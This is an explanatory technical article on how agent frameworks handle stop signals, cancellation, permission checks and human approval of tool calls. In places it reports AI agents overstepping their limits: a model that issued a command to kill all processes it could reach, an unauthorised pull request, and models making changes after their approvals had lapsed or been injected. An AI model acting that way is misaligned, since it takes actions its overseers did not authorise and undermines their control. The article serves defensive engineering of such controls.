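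*Airlock* compares the controls in several other frameworks and protocols, based on their official documentation and released software:

| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | Calls already running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | A streamed run, immediately or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next wait; synchronous tools continue |
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run or many at once | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may already have started |
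| AutoGen 0.7.5 | A run or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools stop and code executors die; synchronous tools finish |
| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | A group of cooperating agents (experimental), or the runtime | Agents that have already received a message continue |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Nothing directly; it has only time and iteration limits | No cancel command reaches them |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 version | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |

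The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools on separate servers. Under its specification, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". This makes sense because the protocol's designers can't know whether every server is able to stop. But a harness that tells the user the action has stopped as soon as it sends the cancellation has no confirmation that it did.

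### Stops at awkward moments

People stop agents often enough that the unusual cases matter. In about three weeks of data from one user of Joshi's harness, Joshi counted 40 turns that the user stopped and 320 that completed.

While the reply is streaming, the harness can close the connection and discard the partial text. Strands Agents does this and warns that its token counts may then be wrong, because the model normally sends usage figures at the end. If the harness runs each tool call as soon as the model finishes writing it, Stop can come too late. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* describes a user who sees mid-reply that the agent has misunderstood and presses Stop, half a second after the agent has sent an email, filed a ticket and started a deployment. It recommends running only read-only calls during the stream and holding the others until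 the reply has ended cleanly. Joshi has the same rule. The wait is a few seconds at most, which seems worthwhile for a Stop button that matches what the user sees on screen.

**During a retry wait.** A stop may arrive while the harness is asleep between retries. When Joshi's model provider asked for a 60-second pause, his harness waited 60.4 seconds, and when the provider reported an overload on every request, the harness kept retrying for about 260 seconds. An ordinary sleep doesn't check for a stop, so the harness should wait for the timer or the stop signal, whichever comes first. It also has to treat the interruption as a stop. If it handles the interruption as an error, which Joshi lists as a failure case, it could retry again or switch to a backup model.

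If an approval request is open when the user stops the agent, the stop has to withdraw the request wherever the system stores it, since closing the window may not be enough. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that the server of OpenCode, a coding agent, kept a pending request while the client disconnected and reattached. This is useful if the user's laptop has gone to sleep, but if the user closed the window to stop the agent, a colleague or another device could still approve the action. In the same study, a harness that restarted with an empty store lost its pending work, so a builder can't assume that every request survives.

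By default, Eino's cancel function stops only the main agent, not the helper agents nested under it. CloudWeGo advises builders who are unsure whether to include nested agents to leave that option off. For a Stop button, the opposite default seems better, because a user who presses Stop probably doesn't know that helpers exist. Eino's graceful and immediate stops for long-running services do include helpers. A2A, the protocol for handing tasks to other agents, has no command to cancel everything, so according to *Airlock*, an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. Even when every helper stops, a command that one of them started may still be running.

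### Why one tool stops and another doesn't

| Where the tool's work runs | What a cancel can do | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Coroutine | Raise an error where the code is waiting | A request it has already sent may succeed |
| Thread | Set a signal for the code to read | Code that never reads it runs to the end |
| Child process | End it by force | Half-written files remain, and processes it started may survive |
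| Remote service | Close the connection, or ask the service to stop | The service may complete the action anyway |

A *coroutine* is a function that hands control back whenever it waits for something, such as a network reply. Python can cancel it by raising an error at that point, which the function can catch to clean up. A coroutine in the middle of a long calculation continues until its next wait. JavaScript code that looks almost identical can't be cancelled this way, because nothing outside a JavaScript promise (an object standing for a result that will arrive later) can interrupt it. Khan found that the same tool logic stopped cleanly in Python but kept running in Node, the usual way to run JavaScript on a server.

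Many older libraries are synchronous, meaning they would block the loop while they wait, so frameworks run them on a separate thread. When the harness cancels such a tool, it usually stops only its own waiting. The thread continues and may, for example, send an email after the harness has reported the run as cancelled. Whether Stop works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one function, which the operator will probably never see. OpenAI's Agents SDK addresses one version of this problem by raising an error during set-up if a builder adds its tool timeout to a synchronous tool. Khan considers this a sound design because the builder doesn't end up relying on a timeout that can't stop the tool.

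The operating system can kill a child process whether or not its code cooperates. It's common to ask the process to exit first and use force a few seconds later, so that it can finish writing a file. The kill also needs to target the right processes. Joshi wants Stop to end the current turn's commands but leave alone background work from earlier turns. In an extreme case that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, a model whose commands were all hanging issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before taking effect.

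A call to a remote service is the hardest to stop because the harness controls only its own end of the connection. Some services accept cancellations, but often only for certain kinds of work. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* says that a client can cancel a model response only if it created the response in background mode.

### Joshi's 30-second command

Joshi tested stopping his own harness while it ran a command. The agent started a 30-second shell command, and the test typed Ctrl-C 4 seconds later. The harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. The harness waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which by convention means success. This happened in all 3 runs.

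The stop check worked and prevented any new model request. The false report was the bigger failure, since anyone who read "aborted" would have had good reason to run the command again. This was avoidable because the harness kept running until the command finished. It could have shown "stopping" for 26 seconds and then reported what happened.

Ctrl-C had not stopped the command, but when Joshi killed the whole harness after 4 seconds, the command stopped too in all 3 runs. After a restart, the harness correctly reported to the model that the outcome was unknown. In a single run with a 3-second timeout, the harness reported that the command had timed out, but the command again finished its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited.

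These results cover one harness in its non-interactive mode, so they provide little evidence about how common the fault is or how the Stop button in the same harness's window behaves. The hard kill may also work less well in other harnesses, where Joshi has seen commands keep running after a crash. Still, the fault appeared three times out of three, which is enough to show that a harness can pass a test for "nothing new starts" and still mislead the user about what it has stopped.

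### Finish the call, kill it, or hold back the commit

Letting a call finish is usually best when the call is short, like a refund, or when interrupting it would leave the work half done in a harmful way, like a database migration. The side effect still happens, but everyone knows that it did. The harness should not report the cancellation until the call finishes, as Khan's fourth clause requires. Letting the call finish works poorly for a half-hour upload of confidential files to the wrong place, because the user wants it to stop now and will accept a partial upload.

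Killing a running call works well for local commands that change nothing important until they end, such as a search or a test run. It is a much worse option for a payment request, because the payment service may still process the payment, and the harness loses the reply that would have shown whether it went through.

The prepare-and-commit tools described earlier avoid this choice for many calls by holding back the commit. *Airlock* implements a final check of this kind for smart-home devices, in a local gateway that shares a lock with incoming stop commands. The check protects only actions that go through the gateway.

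Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, apply a similar idea to the servers that run models. When a user changes the instructions halfway through, the old request may still be producing text. Their system first revokes the old request's permission to publish, then limits how much longer it can run, and lets the new request reuse any completed work that is still valid. In a replay of recorded interruptions from coding agents, the system published no obsolete output.

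Revoking permission before cancelling seems right for tools too. If the harness cancels first, every slow tool has time to commit something before it loses permission. Once the harness has revoked permission, a thread that doesn't stop when cancelled can keep running for another minute without doing harm, provided that its side effects need that permission.

For calls without such a check, it makes sense to combine the other two options by letting the call finish and killing it only if it takes unusually long. The grace period should depend on the tool, since five seconds is more than enough for a refund but too short for a migration.

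### When a second action can undo the first

If a stop comes too late to prevent an action, a *compensating action* can sometimes reverse it. An agent that created a cloud server can delete it, and one that reserved money on a card can release it. Database researchers have used the term *saga* since the 1980s for a sequence in which each step has a matching reverse step. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs the reverse steps for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

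A completed call can be undone as long as a reverse step exists and nobody has acted on the effect in the meantime. OpenAI closed its model's unauthorised pull request quickly, but several people had already seen it and used the method in their own submissions. Reversing a refund is awkward because it means charging the customer again, which may need the customer's consent.

The harness also has to confirm that an effect happened before compensating for it. If a refund's outcome is unknown, for example, the harness has to check with the payment service first, because reversing a refund that never went through charges the customer for nothing.

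A compensating action also conflicts with the stop itself, because it is a new side effect after a stop, which Joshi's rule and Khan's fourth clause are meant to prevent. A builder can resolve this by running the reverse steps before reporting the run as cancelled, or by having a person start them later as a separate task. Running them automatically suits small, fixed steps that the builder wrote in advance, such as releasing a reservation. A separate task seems better for anything that needs judgement, because someone who has just stopped an agent for misunderstanding the job probably doesn't want the same agent to improvise the clean-up.

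### What to record and what to tell the model

Every call that the model issued needs a recorded result, even if the call never ran. The strict model interfaces mentioned earlier require one, and without it the conversation doesn't show whether the call succeeded. If a refund request has no result, the model may treat it as successful and tell the customer that the money is on its way, or treat it as failed and send the request again.

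Frameworks fill these gaps with substitute results. The coding-agent engine described in *Sema Code* (2026) creates a placeholder for each pending call if the interruption comes after the model's reply but before any tool runs. It also distinguishes an ordinary abort from a user's refusal, and keeps the refusal in the conversation permanently. AgentScope writes a result marked as interrupted by the user for each call that was waiting for confirmation. *Agentao* adds a final event to its log for every call that started, so that calls don't appear to run forever.

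The wording matters as much as having a result. Joshi lists 13 ways for a tool call to end, each with its own message to the model. For a stop, the useful distinctions are these:

| What happened | What to tell the model | What the model should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The call never started | It did not run, because someone stopped the run | Find out whether the user still wants it |
| The call was waiting for approval | It did not run, and nobody refused it | Ask again if the action is still needed |
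| The harness killed the call | It did not finish and may have had partial effects | Inspect the result before repeating anything |
| The call finished after the stop | The actual result | Treat the action as done |
| The harness crashed or lost contact | The outcome is unknown | Check with the service before repeating |

Builders often mishandle a stop that arrives while an approval question is open. Joshi describes a harness that tells the model "denied, do not retry" in this case. If the user then asks the agent to continue, it will avoid an action that nobody objected to. *Agentao* may have the same problem, because its messages for cancelled calls carry the same warning against retrying as its messages for denied calls.

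Joshi's own harness doesn't fully follow his advice either. His card on stopping asks for different texts for "did not run" and "did not finish", but his list of endings gives a single fixed sentence for both. The difference is important to a model deciding whether it can safely repeat a call. A call that did not run is safe to repeat, while one that did not finish may already have moved the money. (Some services can recognise a repeated request by its idempotency key, which makes this mistake less costly.)

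After a crash, the harness can determine what happened only if it logged events in the right order. Joshi's harness logs each call with side effects before the tool starts, and each result before the user sees it. A call logged without a result may have taken effect, so the model gets the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Calls that never started get the same message, which is safe but causes unnecessary checks. A separate log entry at the moment the tool starts would distinguish the two cases. The log survives a harness crash but may not survive a power cut, because the harness hands each entry to the operating system without waiting for it to reach the disk.

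The record should show that somebody stopped the run on purpose. Many harnesses resume interrupted work after a restart, and a deliberate stop can look a lot like a crash. Joshi lists a case where a leftover crash marker makes a restarted harness continue work that a person had stopped. In Eino, this can happen by design: CloudWeGo says that if the builder has set up saved checkpoints, an agent continues from where it left off at the next start, after a cancellation as well as after an interruption. The builder can skip the checkpoint when stopping, or write a function that decides what to do with the unfinished work. A user who pauses an agent overnight will want it to continue in the morning, but an operator who stopped the refund agent at refund 12 won't want it to resume with refund 13 after a routine server restart.

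## How do permission and approval checks work at each tool call?

The harness has to decide permission for each tool call, at the same point in the loop where it reads the stop signal. A stop signal applies to every call in a run, but permission can differ between calls to the same tool in the same step. For example, an agent may be allowed to refund $30 to one customer but not $3,000 to another.

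### What a permission covers

A permission check can rarely rely on the tool's name alone, because the arguments determine whether a call such as a refund is routine or seriously harmful. The harness also has to check the rights of the person who set the task, since agents often work through a service account with broader rights. If a trainee with a $50 limit asks for a $400 refund, the payment service receives a valid request from the service account and pays, so the harness has to check the trainee's limit itself. A permission may also no longer be valid when the tool is called, because whoever gave it can withdraw it.

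Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something outside what a person or policy had approved. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, and the product simply ran something it didn't cover. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. Some examples:

| Approved | What ran | What the check left out |
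|---|---|---|
| A command in one directory | The same command in another directory | The working directory |
| The command on the screen | That command with arguments the screen omitted | The hidden arguments |
| A plugin at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch of the same name | The exact version |
| A command that runs a script | The same command, after someone rewrote the script | The script's contents |
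| A queued action | The same action, after the policy had become stricter | The current policy |

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common these faults are elsewhere. The case of the rewritten script is difficult because the command and its arguments were identical both times.

### How a grant goes stale

Suppose a support manager starts the refund agent at 9:00, and the harness checks when the request arrives that she may issue refunds of up to $500. At 9:05 the agent reads an angry complaint and decides to use the refund tool to compensate that customer. At 9:10 the manager withdraws permission for one account because she suspects fraud. At 9:20 she moves to another team and loses her right to issue refunds. If the harness relies on the 9:00 check, none of these events changes what the agent can do.

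Rereading her permissions before each call catches the withdrawal and the role change, but not the compensation payment, because at 9:05 she still had permission to issue refunds and only the task had drifted. Software can catch that drift only if the grant is narrow enough to compare with the call, such as a list of order numbers with a maximum amount for each.

A blunter option is to remove tools when drift becomes likely. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a "fence" that removes an agent's Send tool once untrusted content arrives, because that content might include a prompt injection (text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions). The fence is easy to enforce, but it also blocks legitimate replies to anything the agent has just read.

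Agents can't be relied on to notice stale permissions themselves. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition partway through the task. With no signal about the alteration, four of the models made an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs each. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider didn't refuse. The models had no way to discover the alteration in some runs, but in the 14 runs per model where an ordinary read would have revealed it, the same four models still went ahead in 8 to 13. Adding a tool for checking the approval's status cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised changes from 25 to 2, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's only from 30 to 22.

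### A pre-call hook, step by step

A pre-call hook runs after the model requests a tool call and before the tool starts. Strands Agents' *Lesson 5* explains that the model chooses which tools to use, but hooks run every time, whatever the model's reasoning. But a hook covers only the tools it checks, so a hook on a delete tool won't stop a shell command that deletes the same file.

After intercepting the call, the hook reads the arguments. This is hard for tools that accept commands, because the hook has to interpret the text exactly as the tool will. Joshi recommends reading each shell command in two ways. In the strict reading, the hook lets a command run without asking only if it can account for every character. In the permissive reading, it looks for anything that a prohibition might cover. A single reading can't be both precise enough to approve commands and broad enough to catch prohibited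 ones. Joshi's own harness doesn't meet this standard yet.

The hook then applies the rules, which can allow the call, deny it or send it to a person. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, the rules decide the clear cases and only ambiguous calls go to the user. The agent pauses for an answer, and the call is blocked if the user rejects it or doesn't respond within a time limit. Deciding the clear cases automatically reduces the number of prompts, and people who face too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

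If a tool call is denied, Joshi wants the message to the model to identify the source of the denial, such as a person, a rule, or the lack of anyone to ask, because a bare "denied" invites workarounds. He leaves open whether models then try the same action in another form.

#### Deleting two files in Strands Agents

Strands Agents' *Interrupts* gives an example of an approval hook for an agent that deletes old files. The model's reply might contain two calls, one to inspect some files and one to delete two of them.

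1. Strands fires an event before each call, with the tool's name and arguments. The hook ignores the inspection because it checks only the delete tool.
2. For the deletion, the hook raises an interrupt that includes the two file paths. The loop ends, and the application receives a list of open interrupts.
3. The application shows the paths to a person, then calls the agent again with the answer and the interrupt's identifier.
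4. The hook runs a second time for the same call, and the interrupt now returns the answer instead of pausing. Anything other than "y" cancels the deletion, and the model learns that the user denied permission.

Strands runs any concurrent call that no hook has interrupted, so the inspection runs without waiting for the person's decision. That is harmless here, but if the second call sent an email telling a customer that their files were gone, the email would go out even if the person then refused the deletion.

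In Strands, a hook can interrupt a single agent only at the event before each tool call, so there is no built-in way to pause a whole batch of calls. To hold every call in a reply, the hook has to interrupt each one. In groups of agents, a hook can also pause before an agent starts, which is the nearest equivalent to a batch pause.

A later example in the documentation, on saving sessions, adds a third answer, "t" for trust, and stores it so that the person doesn't have to answer again. The stored value doesn't include any file paths, so someone who answers "t" to approve deleting two old log files also approves every later deletion in that session.

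### One interception layer for 14 frameworks

A hook written for Strands doesn't protect an agent built with another framework. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that works with 14 frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. A small library modifies the model provider's client software while the program runs. When a reply contains a tool call, the library holds it and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway.

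The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a query. It then checks the call against the builder's policies. In the paper's simplified code, the gateway blocks any call that violates a policy, holds any other call that matches a high-risk pattern for a person to review, and lets the rest through. While a call is on hold, the agent runs no tools and sends no model requests, and the library checks for a decision every 2 seconds for up to 5 minutes.

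AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "OR" in their conditions. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds on a local installation.

The perfect score shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they target. Yuan and colleagues drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques and acknowledge that new variants may get through. The false-alarm rate is per call, so an agent that makes 100 calls of a similar mix would trigger about one false alarm. An agent that mostly queries databases would probably trigger more.

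One of the paper's sample policies shows how hard it is to read arguments correctly. It forbids changes to a database by running a case-sensitive search for words such as DROP and DELETE. Databases also accept these words in lower case, so "drop table" would pass this policy as printed, although the pattern scan might still catch it.

A bigger limitation is that AEGIS mostly checks for dangerous content, and a $400 refund to the wrong customer contains none. A policy could cap the refund amount, but the text of the call doesn't show whether the customer is owed the money. AEGIS also misses calls that don't go through the modified client software.

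### The order of the checks

A stop signal, a prohibition, a permission rule and an approval can all apply to the same call and disagree about it. The order in which the harness consults them then decides what happens. The safest order seems to be this:

```
check_call(call):
    approval = none
    repeat:
        if the run is stopped:            return STOPPED
        if a prohibition covers the call: return DENIED
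        rule = permission_rules(call)
        if rule is "deny":                return DENIED
        if rule is "allow":               return RUN
        if approval covers this call:     return RUN
        approval = ask_person(call)       # may take minutes
        if the person rejected it:        return DENIED
```

The stop check comes first because a stop makes the other checks unnecessary, and because those checks can use up an approval. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, an approval works once and is used up even if the tool then fails. If a harness used up such an approval before reading the stop signal, the user would have to approve the same call again after resuming. Checking the stop first also lets the harness report to the model that the run was stopped, rather than that someone refused the action.

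Fixed prohibitions cover things the agent must never do, such as reading login keys. They come before the permission rules because some of those rules may come from people with no authority to lift a prohibition. For example, a downloaded repository can include its own "allow" rules. Joshi's principle is that no later layer can turn a refusal into permission, and he lists a hook whose "allow" overrides a deny rule as a typical failure. This principle held in tests on his harness. His stricter rule, that the harness decides refusals before it checks anything else, does not hold there, so the argument for the full order is based more on reasoning than on experience.

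Approval comes last because it is slow and takes a person's attention. If the harness asks first and applies the prohibitions afterwards, people spend time approving calls that can never run. If it treats the approval as final, one careless click overrides the prohibition. Strands Agents runs all the hooks on an event even if one raises an interrupt, so it may unintentionally ask a person to approve a call that another hook is cancelling. Putting all the checks into one hook avoids this.

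#### An approval after the stop

Suppose the agent requests approval for a $400 refund at 14:00, and the operator stops the run at 14:02. At 14:05, a colleague who still has the request open taps "Allow". A harness that checks for a stop only before requesting approval would still pay the refund. In the code above, the harness returns to the top of the loop after receiving the answer, so it detects the stop before paying.

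The stop should also have withdrawn the request. If each request has its own identifier, an option Joshi describes, the harness can recognise and refuse an answer to a withdrawn request. Some harnesses have a single slot for "the current request", so if the agent has moved on to another question by the time the colleague taps, the tap can approve an action the colleague never saw.

In Strands, the loop has already ended while the agent waits for an answer, so the cancel function has no running loop to stop. The application has to record the stop itself and discard any answer that arrives afterward.

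### Why an approval should name the exact arguments

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which Alice approves a reply that her agent is about to send. If her approval covers the next use of the Send tool with any arguments, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data first. The injected call also uses up the approval, so the harness refuses Alice's real reply. If she instead approves the exact arguments, the injected call succeeds only if it sends the reply she approved.

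Products differ in what they tie an approval to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions among the products that tie it to the tool rather than the literal command. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval component matches answers to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the toolkit for OpenHands, a coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK stores each decision under the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which is safer.

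*Agenra* records the operation and the value and origin of every argument in a single-use permit. The call must still pass the ordinary rules, so an approval can't authorise anything they forbid.

Exact matching also protects an approval on its way back to the server. In Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, a paused call goes to the user's device, which returns it when the user approves. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* explains that the server compares the returned call with its own record and rejects it if the input has changed. Otherwise, someone who controlled the device could show a $50 transfer and send back one for $5,000. The Go version allows deliberate edits, so an approver can correct an amount, but a server with untrusted callers has to reject such edits explicitly.

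Exact approvals mean more prompts. Joshi describes broader "always allow" options that cover any command with the same beginning, or a whole tool. He requires a byte-for-byte match only for commands that leave the sandbox, where even an extra space triggers a new prompt. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a broad grant for running tests does far less damage than one for payments.

### Checking the approval again at execution

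An approval can be out of date even when its arguments are correct. In Genkit's Go version, a paused turn never expires, so a manager could approve Friday's refund on Monday without knowing that a colleague had already paid it by hand. But the tool runs again from the start after approval, so the builder can have it reread the order before issuing the refund.

LangChain doesn't do this by default. In 23 runs of one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval or the facts behind it changed while a call was waiting for a person. The agents attempted 28 writes, and LangChain carried out all of them without valid authority. In matching runs with a second check before the tool and another at the service, none of the 28 writes went through.

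The second check must test every condition against the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but withdraws the new approval. If the check tests separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches version 8, the old approval passes the first test and the withdrawn one passes the second, although no valid approval exists. Formally, the rule should be ∃*a* ∀*c* (some single approval *a* meets every condition *c*), but the faulty check tests ∀*c* ∃*a* (for every condition, some approval meets it). Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in constructed cases, not in the 17 advisories.

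Approval checks can be too broad. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four needless refusals per model. It makes more sense to tie the approval to the fields the approver relied on.

Rechecking from inside the harness also has limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that when Lilienthal and Hong combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and fused tools, the share of runs with a check-to-use flaw fell only from 12% to 8%.

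### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Some calls are acceptable only after certain other calls. The simplest rule of this kind is a counter. In *Lesson 5*, a hook allows each tool three calls per request and resets the count whenever the application invokes the agent. In Strands, invoking the agent is also how an application resumes it after a pause, so a builder who combines the counter with approvals should test whether each approval resets the count.

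Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for more complex rules. One of its examples is a shop's customer service agent that must identify a customer before looking up an order. Agent-C expresses this as a "before" rule:

∀*t*: (call *t* is *P* and meets φ₁) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: (call *t′* is *P′* and meets φ₂)

Here, *P* is the order lookup and *P′* is the identification. The condition φ₁ can limit the rule to certain lookups, and φ₂ requires that the identification succeeded and that the customer owns the order. Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of all calls so far and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the call doesn't run and the model has to write another one. Agent-C can rewind an open-weight model's output to the start of the rejected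 call, but with a closed model it has to send the prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark:

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
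| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, for example by sending a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. Newer models may break fewer rules without such checks. The checks also raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, an open model.

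The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C can't run a call that breaks a written rule. Blocking calls also didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, which is more informative. Part of the increase in completed tasks comes from the scoring, though, which counts a task as a failure if the agent broke a rule to complete it.

What these checks catch depends on their written rules. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed rule only checks whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card", so something else has to verify that the card exists and belongs to the customer. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records a confirmation. The agent calls this tool itself, so the rule establishes only that the agent recorded a confirmation, which is much weaker than having a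 person operate the approval gate.

The result of a "before" rule can also become outdated. Once the customer has identified themselves, the rule stays satisfied for the rest of the run, even if the shop locks the account ten minutes later. Agent-C can read the account's current state just before a call, but this check is reliable only if no other process changes that state between the read and the call.

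Agent-C also supports "after" rules, such as requiring the agent to close every file it opens. A stop can break such a rule by ending the run between the two calls. The stop should still take priority, and the builder's clean-up code can close the file without giving the agent another turn.

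## Do the stop and approval controls in current frameworks hold?

All of these checks rely on the framework to keep paused actions paused and cancelled runs cancelled. Khan tested this in *Stop Means Stop* on six open-source frameworks: LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI 1.15.1.

The six differ in how they run concurrent tasks. The two versions of LangGraph work in rounds, LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, Microsoft's framework sends messages to several handlers, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls from one model reply in parallel. Khan wanted this variety because a fault that appears in all of these designs is unlikely to come from a quirk in one scheduler.

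The basic tests replace the language model with a script that requests the same calls every time, and each tool writes to a log when its side effect happens. Khan compared the log with the outcome the calling program received, such as a pause or a cancellation. The results were the same in at least three separate environments. Tests like these can establish what behavior a framework permits, but not how often that behavior occurs in practice, which Khan tried to measure separately.

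The paper is a single-author preprint that ends by proposing Khan's own software as the remedy, so he has some reason to present the failures as serious. He is fairly open about the limits, though, and most of the caveats below come from his paper.

### An email goes out while the refund waits

Suppose the refund agent's reply contains two calls. One pays a refund that needs a manager's approval. The other emails the customer to say the money is on its way, and the email tool has no approval rule.

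1. At 14:00 the framework starts both calls.
2. The refund reaches its approval gate and waits.
3. The email tool sends the email.
4. The framework returns control to the application, which shows the manager the approval request.
5. At 14:05 the manager rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that can request approval before an action. He left out CrewAI because the control he examined collects feedback only after the tool has run. A manager who responded faster couldn't stop the email, because it goes out before the request appears on anyone's screen. When Khan varied the pause on LangGraph from 0 to 2 seconds, the sibling call ran in all 20 repetitions at each length.

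The 1,000 random workflows mentioned earlier show more precisely where the fault is. Each was a tree of three to eight tasks, with one approval gate and one to three side effects in random places.

| Position of the side effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| In parallel with the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| In parallel with the gate, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

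In the last row, every LangGraph action behind the gate waited for the decision, but the gate doesn't hold actions that run alongside it. LangGraph therefore passes this test under the narrow reading of "gated" discussed earlier and fails it every time under Khan's wider reading. Under either reading, an approval rule on one tool doesn't protect the others, so every tool with side effects needs its own rule or has to run in a later round than the gate.

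Khan argues that the frameworks can't fix this without a tradeoff. When one of several parallel branches waits for a person, the framework can hold the side effects of the other branches too, which makes the agent slower. It can let them go ahead, which is what happens now. Or it can require a component outside the step, such as the *admission gate* that Khan built, to release each side effect before the tool may perform it. This seems right, but the slowdown from the first option may be small, because only branches with side effects would have to wait and lookups could continue.

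### A refund repeats after the approval

The next failure happens when a run resumes. Suppose one LangGraph task issues a refund and then asks a manager whether to close the customer's account.

1. The task pays the refund.
2. The task asks its question, and the run pauses.
3. An hour later, the manager answers.
4. LangGraph reruns the task from its first line, which pays the refund again.
5. The task reaches the question a second time, receives the manager's answer and continues.

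Both versions of LangGraph did this in Khan's tests. LangGraph's documentation describes the behaviour, so it is a design decision that builders need to know about. They can avoid the second refund by putting the payment in its own task. In the random workflows, which kept side effects and the gate in separate tasks, the gate's task reran on resume all 1,000 times, but each completed side effect happened only once.

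LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK passed this test because they keep the results of finished work. Microsoft's framework passed even when a new process restored the run from its saved state.

LlamaIndex's clean result depends on where the workflow pauses. According to its *durable workflows* page, completed steps don't run again, but a step still in progress when the application saved its state restarts from the beginning. The page therefore warns that side effects in a step "need to be safe to repeat". A builder who puts the refund and the approval question in one step could issue the refund twice, as in LangGraph.

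#### Newer versions and crashes

In August, Khan (2026) followed this up in *Resume Means Resume* with tests of saving and resuming runs in newer releases, including LangGraph 1.2.9, LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 and CrewAI 1.15.2. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a saved run continues "without re-running completed work", but in the tests CrewAI reran completed methods that had side effects. Khan tested six releases dated April to July 2026 and found this in every one that could restore a run.

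LangGraph can save a function's result so that the function doesn't run again. This worked when a run resumed after an approval, but when Khan killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done. A builder who tests only the approval path would miss this failure.

Part of the trouble with crashes may lie in how LangGraph writes to storage. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes the safest of its three storage settings as writing every checkpoint before the run continues. Khan filed a bug report about this setting. LangGraph sends the record of a finished action and the checkpoint that replaces it to storage without fixing which gets written first. If the process crashes between the two writes, one machine may repeat the action while another, crashing at the same point, doesn't. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated side effect on different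 operating systems, making this the best independently confirmed of the failures Khan describes. Maintainers and users proposed three fixes.

#### Two answers to one request

The follow-up also tests what happens when the same approval request is answered twice. A second answer does nothing if it arrives after the first has taken effect. But if several processes deliver an answer at the same moment, each of them can run the approved action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the action ran once per process, and with two processes on separate machines it ran twice in all 10 repetitions. This can happen until the approved action finishes running, so a slow payment is at greater risk of being duplicated than a quick one.

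An agent in an ordinary web product could issue the same refund twice if a manager double-clicks "Approve" and two servers each handle one click. An idempotency key at the payment service would prevent the second refund.

LangGraph lets a person go back to a saved approval point and answer again, but version 1.2.9 stores the second answer and never uses it. A person who changes a yes to a no would still get the result of the yes.

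### Effects that land after a cancellation or timeout

Orphaned effects and late effects after a timeout both happen because the framework stops waiting for a tool that is still running. In this illustration, the refund tool runs on a separate thread and takes 5 seconds to reach its commit point.

| Time | If the operator cancels | If a deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The refund tool starts | The refund tool starts |
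| 2 s | The framework reports the run as cancelled | The application reports a timeout |
| 3 s | The operator tells the customer that the refund won't happen | An automatic retry starts the refund again |
| 5 s | The thread pays the refund | The first thread pays the refund |
| 8 s | | The second thread pays it again |

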